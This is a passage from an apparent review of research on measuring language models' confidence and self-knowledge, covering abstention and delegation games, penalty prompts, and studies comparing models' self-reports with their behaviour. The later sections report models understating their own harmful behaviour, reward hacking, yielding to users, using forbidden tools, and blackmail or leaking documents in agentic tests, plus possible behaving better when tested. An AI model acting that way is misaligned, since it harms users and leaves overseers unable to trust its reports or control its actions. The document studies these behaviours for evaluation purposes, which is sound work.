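In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently, answer if it was more than a given percentage sure, and otherwise reply 5 to seek advice from an all-knowing model. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction exactly. With confidence and threshold both in percent, the fitted curves put the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain at

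$$T_{50} \approx 1.80\,c - 97.6.$$

A model that obeyed the instruction would abstain half the time when the threshold equalled its confidence ($T_{50} = c$). At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time under a threshold of only 46%. At about 54% confidence, it would do so even under a threshold of zero, where it should always answer. It therefore used both its confidence and the instruction, but leaned strongly towards abstaining. A tester would have to correct for this before inferring confidence from a single choice.

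The same prompt failed on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% and on only 34.4% at thresholds above 80%. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold, where it should always abstain. The researchers used the paraphrase that made Gemma abstain on every question at that threshold.

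Choosing a prompt this way is reasonable for studying how abstention works once it occurs, but it can't show how often Gemma would abstain under a prompt not chosen for that purpose. Seven of the 20 paraphrases fell short of 80%, so a tester who had tried only one wording might have reported that Gemma can't follow a threshold.

In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. A tester who wants to predict what a model will do, rather than whether it is right, should therefore collect both measures.

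### Penalties that hardly change behaviour

The instructed threshold gives the model its decision rule. Wang and colleagues used a framework called RiskEval to test whether models could work out the rule from a penalty. They ran the points game with penalties (λ) from 0.1 to 100, which correspond to thresholds, λ/(1+λ), from 9% to 99%. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, all from 2025, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (science) and GSM8K (school maths).

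The models hardly abstained more often as the penalty rose, and they still answered nearly every question. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, so higher confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering.

To compare penalties of different sizes, Wang and colleagues divided the average score by 1 + λ. For a model that answers everything with accuracy $a$, this gives

$$\frac{a-\lambda(1-a)}{1+\lambda} = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

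which is its accuracy minus the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash scored −0.517, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. A model that never abstained would score this with an accuracy somewhere between 39% and 47%.

The researchers then decided for the model, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold and counting it as an abstention otherwise. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose to −0.169. The table shows four of the ten models under the same conditions.

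| Model | Average stated confidence | Score by its own choices | Score with the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76.1% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 nano | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 Next, thinking | 93.5% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule raised every model's score, but abstaining on every question would have scored zero, which is better than any figure in the table. GPT-5 nano gained the most, mainly because its stated confidence seldom reached the 91% needed at λ = 10, so the rule made it abstain on almost everything. These gains don't show that stated confidence picked out the right answers. GPQA Diamond provides slightly better evidence, because the rule raised Gemini 3 Flash's score there from −0.063 to 0.007, just above zero. On the maths problems, the rule slightly lowered GPT-5 nano's score, because its stated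 confidence averaged about 81% even though nearly all its answers were right.

RiskEval shows that Gemini 3 Flash, with a stated confidence of 88%, would usually still answer under this prompt when the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one. A direct question about confidence would miss this, and a user who saw only the 88% might expect the model to abstain. A tester who assumed that the model was maximising its score would wrongly take an answer at λ = 100 as a sign of more than 99% confidence.

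The prompt may partly explain this, however. A request for the model's best answer and its confidence came straight after the scoring rule, and it reads like an instruction to answer. Wang and colleagues kept that request when they added an instruction to use confidence in deciding whether to abstain, and almost nothing changed. They conclude that simple prompt engineering can't easily override the models' inclination to answer, but two versions of one prompt are too few to establish that.

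### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried announcing a reward for abstaining. Their main tests used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about little-known subjects. The prompt stated the payoffs, asked for a confidence between 0 and 1, and told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. A model that abstained then had to give its best guess, so the researchers could check whether it would have been wrong.

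One measure of how well a model targets its abstentions is the share of its wrong answers that it withholds minus the share of its right answers that it withholds. The score is 1 if the model withholds all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and about 0 if it abstains at random. Based on the totals in the second phase of Kumaran's study, GPT-4o scores roughly 0.63 − 0.53 = 0.10.

GPT-5 mini, which Wang and colleagues had also tested, scored 0.21 when it was told it would get 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Also offering 0.4 points for abstaining raised the score to 0.38. Adding five general principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, raised it to 0.44. Across the three prompts, the share of questions it answered fell from 85% to 69% to 56%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 49% to 42% to 36%.

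A few words about payoffs changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour considerably, but the size of the payoffs hardly mattered, which is consistent with RiskEval. The table shows GPT-5 mini's behaviour without the principles.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Best threshold | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | not stated | 0% | 87.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 76.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% |
| 1 | −1 | not stated | 50% | 84.8% |
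| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% |

The thresholds in the "not stated" rows assume that abstaining is worth zero. With a penalty of 1, introducing a reward of 0.2 for abstaining cut the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points, although it raised the best threshold by only 10. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the threshold by another 30 points but cut the share answered by only 4. The model also answered less often when the best threshold was 20% than when it was 50%, whereas a model that maximised its score would answer more often at 20%.

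Zong and colleagues also raised the penalty from 1 to 100 while keeping the reward for abstaining at 0.4. GPT-5 mini withheld 48.1% of its wrong answers before the change and 47.4% after it. Wang and colleagues had already found that the size of a penalty has little effect, and Zong and colleagues describe their result as complementing that one. The two studies disagree on whether a prompt can make models abstain more. *I-CALM* has the better evidence on this question because it tried many more prompts.

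The change may have come from listing a payoff for "I don't know" rather than from the reward itself. The prompts without a reward listed no payoff for that answer. A prompt that listed a payoff of zero for it would distinguish the two explanations.

Other details of the wording had effects at least as large. Removing the request for confidence from the full prompt cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 56% to 25%, so asking for a confidence and a decision in the same reply can change the decision. When the prompt allowed "I don't know" but mentioned neither payoffs nor confidence, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. An abstention rate describes a model's behavior under a particular prompt, and is weak evidence of its confidence until the tester has tried other wordings.

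For some models, but not all, letting the model decide whether to answer works better than applying a cut-off to its stated confidence. Zong and colleagues compared the full prompt with a cut-off chosen to leave the same share of questions answered. The cut-off targeted errors better for GPT-5 mini, scoring 0.48 against 0.44. The full prompt did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33) and Llama 3 8B (0.49 against 0.28).

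### The Delegate Game

Ackerman's Delegate Game replaces abstention with a teammate. He tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on 447 science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The game has three steps:

1. The model answers every question in an ordinary test. The tester records whether each answer is right and, where possible, the token probabilities.
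2. The model sees a record of 50 other questions. The record shows its own answers without marks, and whether a teammate got each question right.
3. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. Its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below 40%. The threshold comes from the teammate's record, so the prompt doesn't need to state a penalty or a percentage. The teammate's results are also evidence of how hard the questions are, which may differ from the model's general idea of what people find hard.

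Ackerman tested whether models delegated more on questions they had got wrong in the first step. To control for surface features, he used partial correlation, which measures the relationship that remains after removing what the other variables predict. Those variables were scientific field and human-rated difficulty for GPQA, and topic and answer type for SimpleQA. In both sets, he also controlled for the question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models with token probabilities, he added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

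Many models showed a significant relationship, but the highest partial correlation for any of the 17 models on any of the four question sets was 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the remaining variation. Few models showed the effect on all four sets.

Correctness is a poor stand-in for confidence, since a model can be sure and wrong. For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the token probabilities in the first step:

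$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and highest when the options share it equally. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so entropy accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variation. Newer models tended to do better on both measures.

Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were that they would get each question right, so delegation's advantage over a direct question can be measured. Stated confidence was usually more closely related to surface features, and less closely related to entropy, than delegation decisions were. He also tried the points game with a penalty of 1, and decisions there followed the estimated difficulty for people more closely than delegation did. The teammate therefore seems to reduce the influence of apparent difficulty, though it doesn't remove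 it. In the Delegate Game, surface features often predicted decisions at least as well as correctness or entropy did. Several models delegated more on questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them.

A mechanical explanation that requires no judgement of confidence is also possible. When delegating is offered alongside answers A to D, it can become the most likely choice simply because the model has spread its probability thinly over the four answers. Option 5 in Kumaran's experiment has the same weakness. Ackerman tested this explanation by having selected models first choose only whether to answer or delegate, then showing them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect was smaller, but most of these models still showed it.

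The practical benefit was slight. A model that delegated well would raise the team's score above what either player could achieve alone, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. One reason is that some models were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman found this bias towards answering in nearly all his tests of OpenAI models and suggests that it may explain GPT-5's weak result.

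### The Second Chance Game

A model might be able to tell that it can answer a question without being able to predict its answer. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether it can make that prediction. Ackerman shows the model a question from the ordinary test again, with its earlier answer hidden. He tells the model that the earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

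Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. As a control, Ackerman told them that their response had been lost in transmission and asked them to choose again. If $n$ is the share of answers that change in this neutral version and $g$ the share that change in the game, the score is

$$\frac{g-n}{1-n}.$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores 0.375. Many models scored above zero, but the best changed only about half as many answers as they should have.

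A model could also score above zero by choosing at random, choosing an implausible option or making its output more erratic. Ackerman tested for each of these on the multiple-choice questions, using models with token probabilities:

- **Random choice.** A model that guessed would be right only at the chance rate on the questions it had missed before. Every model with a raised score did better than that.
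- **Implausible options.** A model that avoided its first answer by reasoning about it should often move to the option it had ranked second. Most models did, but a few didn't do so clearly enough to rule out this strategy.
- **Erratic output.** The entropy of the model's probabilities would rise. It rose for Grok 3, Qwen 3 and some of the Gemini models.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all the checks on both question sets, but they weren't the best performers in the Delegate Game. This result supports Ackerman's view that predicting an answer and judging confidence in it are separate skills.

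The models were less likely to change answers they had been sure of. Ackerman takes this as a sign that they don't predict their answers the way people do. A model may instead predict its answer correctly but keep it because it has good reason to doubt that the answer was wrong. Running the game only on questions the model had answered wrong would reduce this problem, but it would leave fewer questions, and the model would have been less confident in most of its answers to them.

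A direct question, such as "What did you answer last time?", would test something similar, but a model could respond by solving the problem again and reporting the result. The game doesn't fully prevent this either. A model that can reason before replying could solve the problem, note the answer and pick another one, which would follow the instruction without any special access to the model's own workings.

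### Looking things up and standing by an answer

Besides the prediction-market bets, Pal and colleagues tested their seven models on two decisions that are common in deployed systems. In one experiment, a model could call a search tool before answering. In the other, a user challenged an answer the model had given. In both experiments, they compared the model's decision with its confidence, which they measured separately.

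The models didn't reliably search when their confidence was low. When challenged, they sometimes gave up answers they had been confident in and kept answers they had been less sure of. Asking them directly how confident they were would not have revealed either problem.

What counts as a fault in the search experiment depends on how good the tool is and what it costs. Suppose a search leads to a right answer with probability $s$ and costs $k$, measured as a fraction of the value of a right answer. The model should then search when

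$$c < s - k.$$

If a tool succeeds 90% of the time and each use deducts a tenth of the points awarded for a right answer, the model should search when its confidence is below 80%. If searching carries no penalty, the threshold rises to 90%, so searching at 85% confidence isn't a mistake. Failing to search at 30% is harder to defend, unless the model gives the tool a low chance of success. Both kinds of decision would be easier to judge if the prompt stated the tool's success rate and the penalty for using it.

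A challenge is also evidence, at least if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose they are three times as likely to object when the answer is wrong. After an objection, a confidence of $c$ should become

$$\frac{c}{c + 3(1-c)}.$$

An initial confidence of 90% falls to 75%, and the model should normally keep its answer. An initial confidence of 60% falls to 33%, and the model should switch if another answer is now more likely than that. It is therefore reasonable for a model to change some of its answers, but these should mostly be the ones it was less confident in. However reliable the users are, a model is making a mistake if it gives up its most confident answers while keeping its least confident ones.

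A suitable control would be a neutral request to answer again, like the one in the Second Chance Game. Without it, a tester could mistake ordinary variation between replies for deference to the user.

### How a habit of answering distorts the results

A model that habitually answers will seem more confident than it is in these tasks, as in the points game. In the Delegate Game, it will seem to rate itself above its teammate, and when it has the option to search, it will seem not to need it. When a user objects, a model can seem confident because it habitually stands by its answers, or doubtful because it habitually agrees. In the Second Chance Game, a model that always gives its best answer will repeat itself even if it could have predicted what it would say.

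A tester can measure the habit by including conditions in which the best choice is the same at every level of confidence. The model should never answer when the instructed threshold is 100%, when its teammate is always right, or when the reward for abstaining is very large. Zong and colleagues tested the last condition by offering GPT-5 mini 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer. It still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right, but only 22% of those it would have got wrong. Its choices therefore depended on something related to correctness, even though they didn't follow the payoffs.

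A strong habit of answering also limits how well a model can score. If a model would get half the questions wrong but abstains on only 5% of all questions, it can withhold at most a tenth of its wrong answers, so its score on Zong's measure of targeting can't exceed 0.10, even if every abstention is justified. The ordinary correlation between answering and being right can't exceed about 0.23. A low correlation in the Delegate Game may therefore reflect a reluctance to delegate as much as a lack of self-knowledge.

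Where token probabilities are available, the tester can avoid this limit by recording the probability of abstaining, not only the final choice. For example, a model that answers every question might still give abstaining a 20% probability on the questions it gets wrong and 2% on those it gets right. These probabilities would separate its wrong answers from its right ones well, even though its choices would contain no information about its confidence.

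## Asking the model what it would do

Testers also ask models how they behave, for example how often they refuse harmless requests or give in to pressure. One reason is that watching an agent work through long tasks is far more expensive than asking it a question. There are four ways to find out whether a model does something like yield to a user's mistaken objection.

| Procedure | Example | What the tester records |
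|---|---|---|
| Ask about the trait | "Rate from 1 to 5: I tend to give way when a user disagrees with me." | A rating |
| Describe the situation in general terms | "You answer a chemistry question correctly, and the user insists on another option. In how many of 100 such cases would you switch?" | A predicted rate |
| Show the exact test item | The full question, its options and the user's objection, then: "How likely are you to switch?" | A predicted probability |
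| Put the model in the situation | The model answers the question and the user objects. | Whether the model switches |

Asking a model to predict its response to an exact test item is a self-report, not a scenario-based probe, even though the prompt contains a complete scenario. The tester records the model's prediction about itself. A model can read a user's objection to its answer, predict a 0% chance of changing that answer, and then change it when a user makes the same objection. A multiple-choice question about which of four replies the model would give is also a self-report.

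### Predicting where it will yield

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions with their behaviour on nine tests, including yielding to objections, lying under pressure and using forbidden tools. They tested nine models between June and August 2026. They ran three of these, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without reasoning.

To test yielding, Blandfort and Pawar asked a model 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects, and a simulated user then insisted on a different option. For each subject, they measured the share of initially correct answers that the model gave up. The model also predicted this share, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predictions with the measured shares across 23 subjects set aside for the final test.

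This correlation shows whether a model can predict which kinds of questions it yields on more often, but not whether it can predict how often it yields overall. Suppose a model yields on 10% of history questions, 30% of law questions and 50% of physics questions. If it predicts 40%, 60% and 80%, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is 30 percentage points too high. If it predicts 0% for all three, the predictions don't rank the subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar count the correlation as zero.

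| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation, nine tests | Correlation, yielding |
|---|---|---|
| General description, asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| General description, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.16 | +0.19 |
| Two conflicting values, asked which it would put first | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Two descriptions, asked where it is more likely to act this way | +0.22 | +0.20 |
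| Its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.38 |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 | +0.37 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 | +0.67 |

The direct question was almost useless for predicting where a behaviour would occur. The answers had a split-half reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, so repeating the question would give nearly the same ordering each time. Random variation therefore doesn't explain the poor predictions.

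Among the questions that used only general descriptions, asking the model to compare two situations worked best. One reason may be that the model doesn't have to give a specific rate for its own bad behaviour. But comparisons only rank the situations, so a tester can't use them to tell whether a model yields in 5% or 50% of cases.

### Understating harmful behaviour

When asked directly, models predicted rates that were 19 percentage points too low on average. The gap was largest, at 42 points, on PropensityBench, which puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool when a safe one would work as well. Every model predicted that it would never use the forbidden tool. GPT-5.5 was right, at least under the conditions in the final test, but other models did use the tool, so the predictions didn't show which models would use it.

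Blandfort and Pawar also compared the direct question with the same question about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, asking about the model itself lowered the prediction by 15 points. On a test of knowledge, where a high rate is good, it raised the prediction by 7 points. This suggests that the predictions were biased in the models' favor, since a general tendency to avoid high numbers would have lowered both. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, although they had predicted in advance that self-reports would be too low.

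They recommend the general question as the less biased one. Its average bias is smaller, at −7 points, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, and its individual predictions are no closer to the truth. The average size of the error was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the direct one. On reward hacking, which here means choosing a wrong answer because it earns a higher score, models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high.

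Describing the test in more detail sometimes strengthened the denial. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75% to zero when the prompt explicitly described this as picking the wrong answer to get points.

Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method from opinion surveys that lets models report a sensitive behaviour indirectly. The tester gives the model a list of behaviours, and the model answers only with the number it would show. The tester then repeats this without the sensitive behaviour on the list, and the difference between the average counts estimates that behaviour's rate. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour on four tests with the six smaller models. If the models were withholding a more accurate estimate, this method didn't recover it.

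### What changes when the model sees the item

Showing the exact items raised the average correlation from +0.04 to +0.24. In a separate check on the smaller models, explaining how the test worked without showing any items did not help, so the useful information was in the items. A model that can see a physics question and the user's objection can judge how hard the question is and how plausible the objection sounds.

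Another reader could make the same judgement. The models did about as well when they saw the items and predicted how AI agents in general would behave. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions about itself with the other models' behaviour. The average correlation was +0.25, almost as high as the +0.27 with the model's own behaviour.

This doesn't rule out some self-knowledge. After the researchers removed what other models' behaviour could predict, predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with behaviour, and +0.21 for yielding. But a model could also produce this remaining correlation by reading the items in a way that the other models' average doesn't capture. When asked directly, the three largest models did about as well as the smaller ones (a difference of +0.02), though the 95% interval of −0.12 to +0.17 allows for a modest improvement.

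Models can fail to predict their own harmful behaviour even when they see the whole scenario. In one test, an agent whose goal was under threat could blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. Models that read the full instructions and emails nearly always predicted a 0% chance that they would do harm. Some took the harmful action in up to 85% of runs under certain conditions, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never did. On this test, the predictions alone would not have shown which models did harm.

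### Questionnaires about general tendencies

A prediction for each subject tests whether a model knows where its behaviour varies. Someone choosing between models wants to know instead whether a model that describes itself as more cautious than others really is. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* with 300 questionnaire items, each given 30 times to 25 models available in early 2026.

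Earlier studies had mostly used personality questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour could have meant that human traits don't suit language models. Contreras wrote items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. Of the 300 items, 240 were statements for the model to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were short scenarios with four possible replies. A statistical analysis of the ratings grouped 100 of the statements into five traits.

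To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
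| Guardedness (refuses or acts cautiously) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The self-reports were very repeatable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between the two halves of the runs, but they barely predicted how people rated the replies. Guardedness is the clearest case because its human ratings were the most reliable of the five. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

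Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the maximum that the measures' reliability allows, but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. Contreras suggests that self-reported verbosity reflects unrequested additions more than length, which fits the items.

With only 25 models, most of the individual traits could still have a moderate correlation. The average correlation is estimated more precisely, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The everyday prompts may also have given the models too few chances to show some of the traits. Caution in particular is hard to see when a request gives little reason for it.

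On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings and 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for multiple tests), but it is a reason not to validate a model's self-description using only another model's judgement.

Contreras also found that the rated statements and the short scenarios ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.067. Both formats are self-reports, so the result doesn't show which is closer to behaviour. Each of the 12 tendencies measured had 20 statements but only five scenarios, and an average over five scenarios can depend heavily on which ones the tester wrote.

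### From questionnaire statements to advice

Psychologists measure people's tendencies with situational judgement tests, which ask people to choose what to do in a described situation. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, adapted the method to the advice chatbots give. They reworded statements from established questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to be about advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became one about recommending that others do so.

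From 155 such statements, they generated 2,262 usable scenarios, each with one action that fits the statement and one that opposes it. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Ten people chose the better action in each scenario. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice 20 times per scenario, and a judge model matched each reply to one of the two actions.

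This is close to the fourth procedure, because chatbots do give advice in ordinary use. The main difference is that the prompt required models to commit to one action, whereas they might otherwise set out both options.

Taubenfeld and colleagues warn that a model's questionnaire answers aren't necessarily false when its advice differs from them. A model that usually recommends considering the other person's view may advise against it when that view is harmful. They therefore compared the answers with the advice only in scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that an obviously right answer would be less likely to override the model's general tendency.

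Even there, all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, while most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results may not conflict. Between 30% and 70% of people also chose the impulsive action in these scenarios, so a model that recommends it 55% of the time may be no more impulsive than they are. There is also no rule for converting a rating of 3 out of 7 into a percentage of choices. Ranking the models against one another needs no such conversion, so it is stronger evidence that models' self-ratings often failed to predict how they ranked in the advice they gave.

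If a model predicts that it would stand by its correct answers, giving way to a user who presents good evidence doesn't contradict that prediction. A mismatch between prediction and behavior is easier to interpret when the test includes only correct answers and the user insists they are wrong without offering evidence.

### Choosing, advising and carrying out tasks

A model's behaviour can also depend on its role. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 behaviour patterns, such as financial risk-taking, obedience and organisation. Each scenario made the model choose between two reasonable courses of action. In the four settings, the model chose what it would do itself, advised on everyday life, advised on a task, or carried out a task. The study tested open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024, so the size of the effects may differ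 in current models.

Within one setting, a model's profile (its scores on the 20 patterns) was very consistent. Profiles from two halves of the scenarios had an average correlation of 0.93. Between settings, a model's profile correlations averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. The two advice settings were the most alike, at 0.89, while the settings where the model chose for itself and where it worked on tasks were less alike, at 0.63. For a typical model and pattern, the highest and lowest rates across the four settings differed by 23.4 percentage points.

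A model's prediction of its own behaviour can be accurate for one role and wrong for another. A model might advise a user to stand by a correct claim but abandon its own correct claim while editing that user's document. The tester has to name the role when asking for the prediction and then observe the model in that role.

When models chose for themselves, their answers were also partly self-reports, because the prompt asked what the model would do. The advice settings are closer to ordinary use, since the recommendation is the behaviour. Liu and colleagues' results therefore show that these forms of response differ, but they can't show that a model's hypothetical choices for itself match the actions it would take.

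They also gave the models the original questionnaires, and the answers differed from the scenario results by an average of 22.7 points. The gap was largest for rash action under negative emotion, where models often reported more impulsiveness than they showed in the scenarios. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the reverse for impulsiveness in general. The two studies used different questionnaires and scenarios, so both findings can be right, but a tester can't correct self-reports by assuming that they are always too flattering.

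### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues reported an earlier, more favourable result in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, and argued that the models used knowledge of themselves that wasn't in their training data. They suggest that a model may simulate its reply internally and then report the property. The evidence was unclear for GPT-3.5, the oldest model they discuss, and training didn't improve performance on other related self-knowledge tasks.

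Binder and colleagues also point out that their tasks have no practical use, because a tester who wants to know how a model would respond to a prompt can run the prompt. For the same reason, showing a model an exact test item and asking it to predict its response is useful mainly when running the test would be expensive or dangerous, as with a long task involving real tools.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this type of training on four newer models, using 30,000 examples. A typical question was what the second word of the model's reply would be. They then checked whether the training also helped the models predict their behaviour from general descriptions.

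| Model | Accuracy on single replies, before → after | Correlation with behaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored between 38% and 43% on single replies, so the models clearly learned to predict those replies, but they learned almost nothing about their own general behaviour. These results are compatible because a model can predict how one reply will begin without knowing how often it yields across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the processing behind a reply already contains information about that reply, while no single reply contains the overall rate. They didn't examine the models' internal activity.

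Training on the rates themselves worked better, but the benefit was narrow. In a separate experiment, four models learned to predict how often they would answer Yes to particular kinds of question. Their predictions improved on kinds of question left out of training, but not consistently across other behaviour tests. Training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict, by an average of about 27 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Gemma. A tester therefore has to measure the behaviour again after training.

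### Whether written scenarios predict real use

Scenarios avoid relying on a model's description of itself, but someone still has to write them. Blandfort and Pawar tested how much this matters by having GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from the same general descriptions they had used for self-reports. Each model went through 25 scenarios twice for every condition, and a grader recorded what it did. On average, the results correlated with behaviour on the original tests at only +0.14, although this was the most expensive method in the study. For yielding, the correlation was +0.29.

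The new scenarios were somewhat better for estimating rates, with an average error of 20 points compared with 25 for direct questions. The behaviour still appeared less often in them than in the original tests, by 11 points on average.

Making the scenarios look more like the originals didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.5 was also given ten of the original items, the average correlation was +0.11. On the test in which an agent could blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die, the correlation fell from +0.56 to +0.27. GPT-5.5 copied the email inbox format but seldom recreated the pressure that led models to do harm. The scenarios written from the description alone kept the decision and its pressures, and they ranked the conditions better.

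A scenario that matched the original tests perfectly might still not predict real use, because those tests are also artificial. In the test of yielding, the user objects once to a correct answer on a multiple-choice question. Real users may give reasons, object repeatedly or be right. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Blandfort and Pawar say they couldn't detect this, so it may partly explain why some of the strongest models had rates of zero.

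A closer test would use logged conversations, with the users' permission. The tester would find places where a user objected to a correct answer, cut each conversation just before the model's next reply, and let the model continue it several times. Comparing how often the model gives up the correct answer in these conversations and in written scenarios, for the same model and subjects, would show whether the scenarios predict what happens in use. The tester could also count how often users make such objections in the logs, and use that to estimate how many correct answers the model will give up in practice.

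## Checking that a measure repeats and is about the model itself

Testers should check the ratings or choices they collect before computing a calibration score or interpreting a bet. They should start with the checks that take the least work, because a measure that fails one is seldom worth checking further.

| Check | Procedure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Count how often each rating or choice occurs, separately for right and wrong answers | Right and wrong answers nearly all get the same one |
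| Repetition | Send the same prompt again in a fresh conversation | The same answer gets a different rating |
| Rewording | Keep the answer fixed and reword the request or the scenario | Results change more than they do under plain repetition |
| Second model | Have another model predict the first one's success | Its predictions are as good as the first model's own |

### Whether the answers vary

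Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50%.

To screen for this, Cacioli divided the ratings into high and low at 50% and calculated two rates:

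$$L = P(\text{high} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad F = P(\text{low} \mid \text{right}).$$

A model with $L$ near 1 gives high confidence ratings to almost all its wrong answers, and one with $F$ near 1 gives low ratings to almost all its right answers. Both can have an AUROC of 0.5, so that score doesn't distinguish the two faults. The screen rejects a measure if $L$ is at least 0.95 or $F$ is at least 0.5, with some allowance for sampling error. It also rejects a measure with fewer than three distinct values or with more than 95% of ratings on one side of the cut. All seven models failed the screen, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683 because the few lower ratings carried some information about which answers were right.

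Whether a model passes the screen depends heavily on the confidence threshold. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) applied a revised screen to 33 models answering up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The median model stated at least 90% confidence for 91% of its answers. At a threshold of 50%, 24 of the 33 models failed, but at 90% or 95%, 28 or 29 passed. Failing at 50% therefore shows that 50% is a useless threshold for that model, but its ratings may still rank its answers fairly well. A tester should choose the threshold in advance, ideally the one that the application will use.

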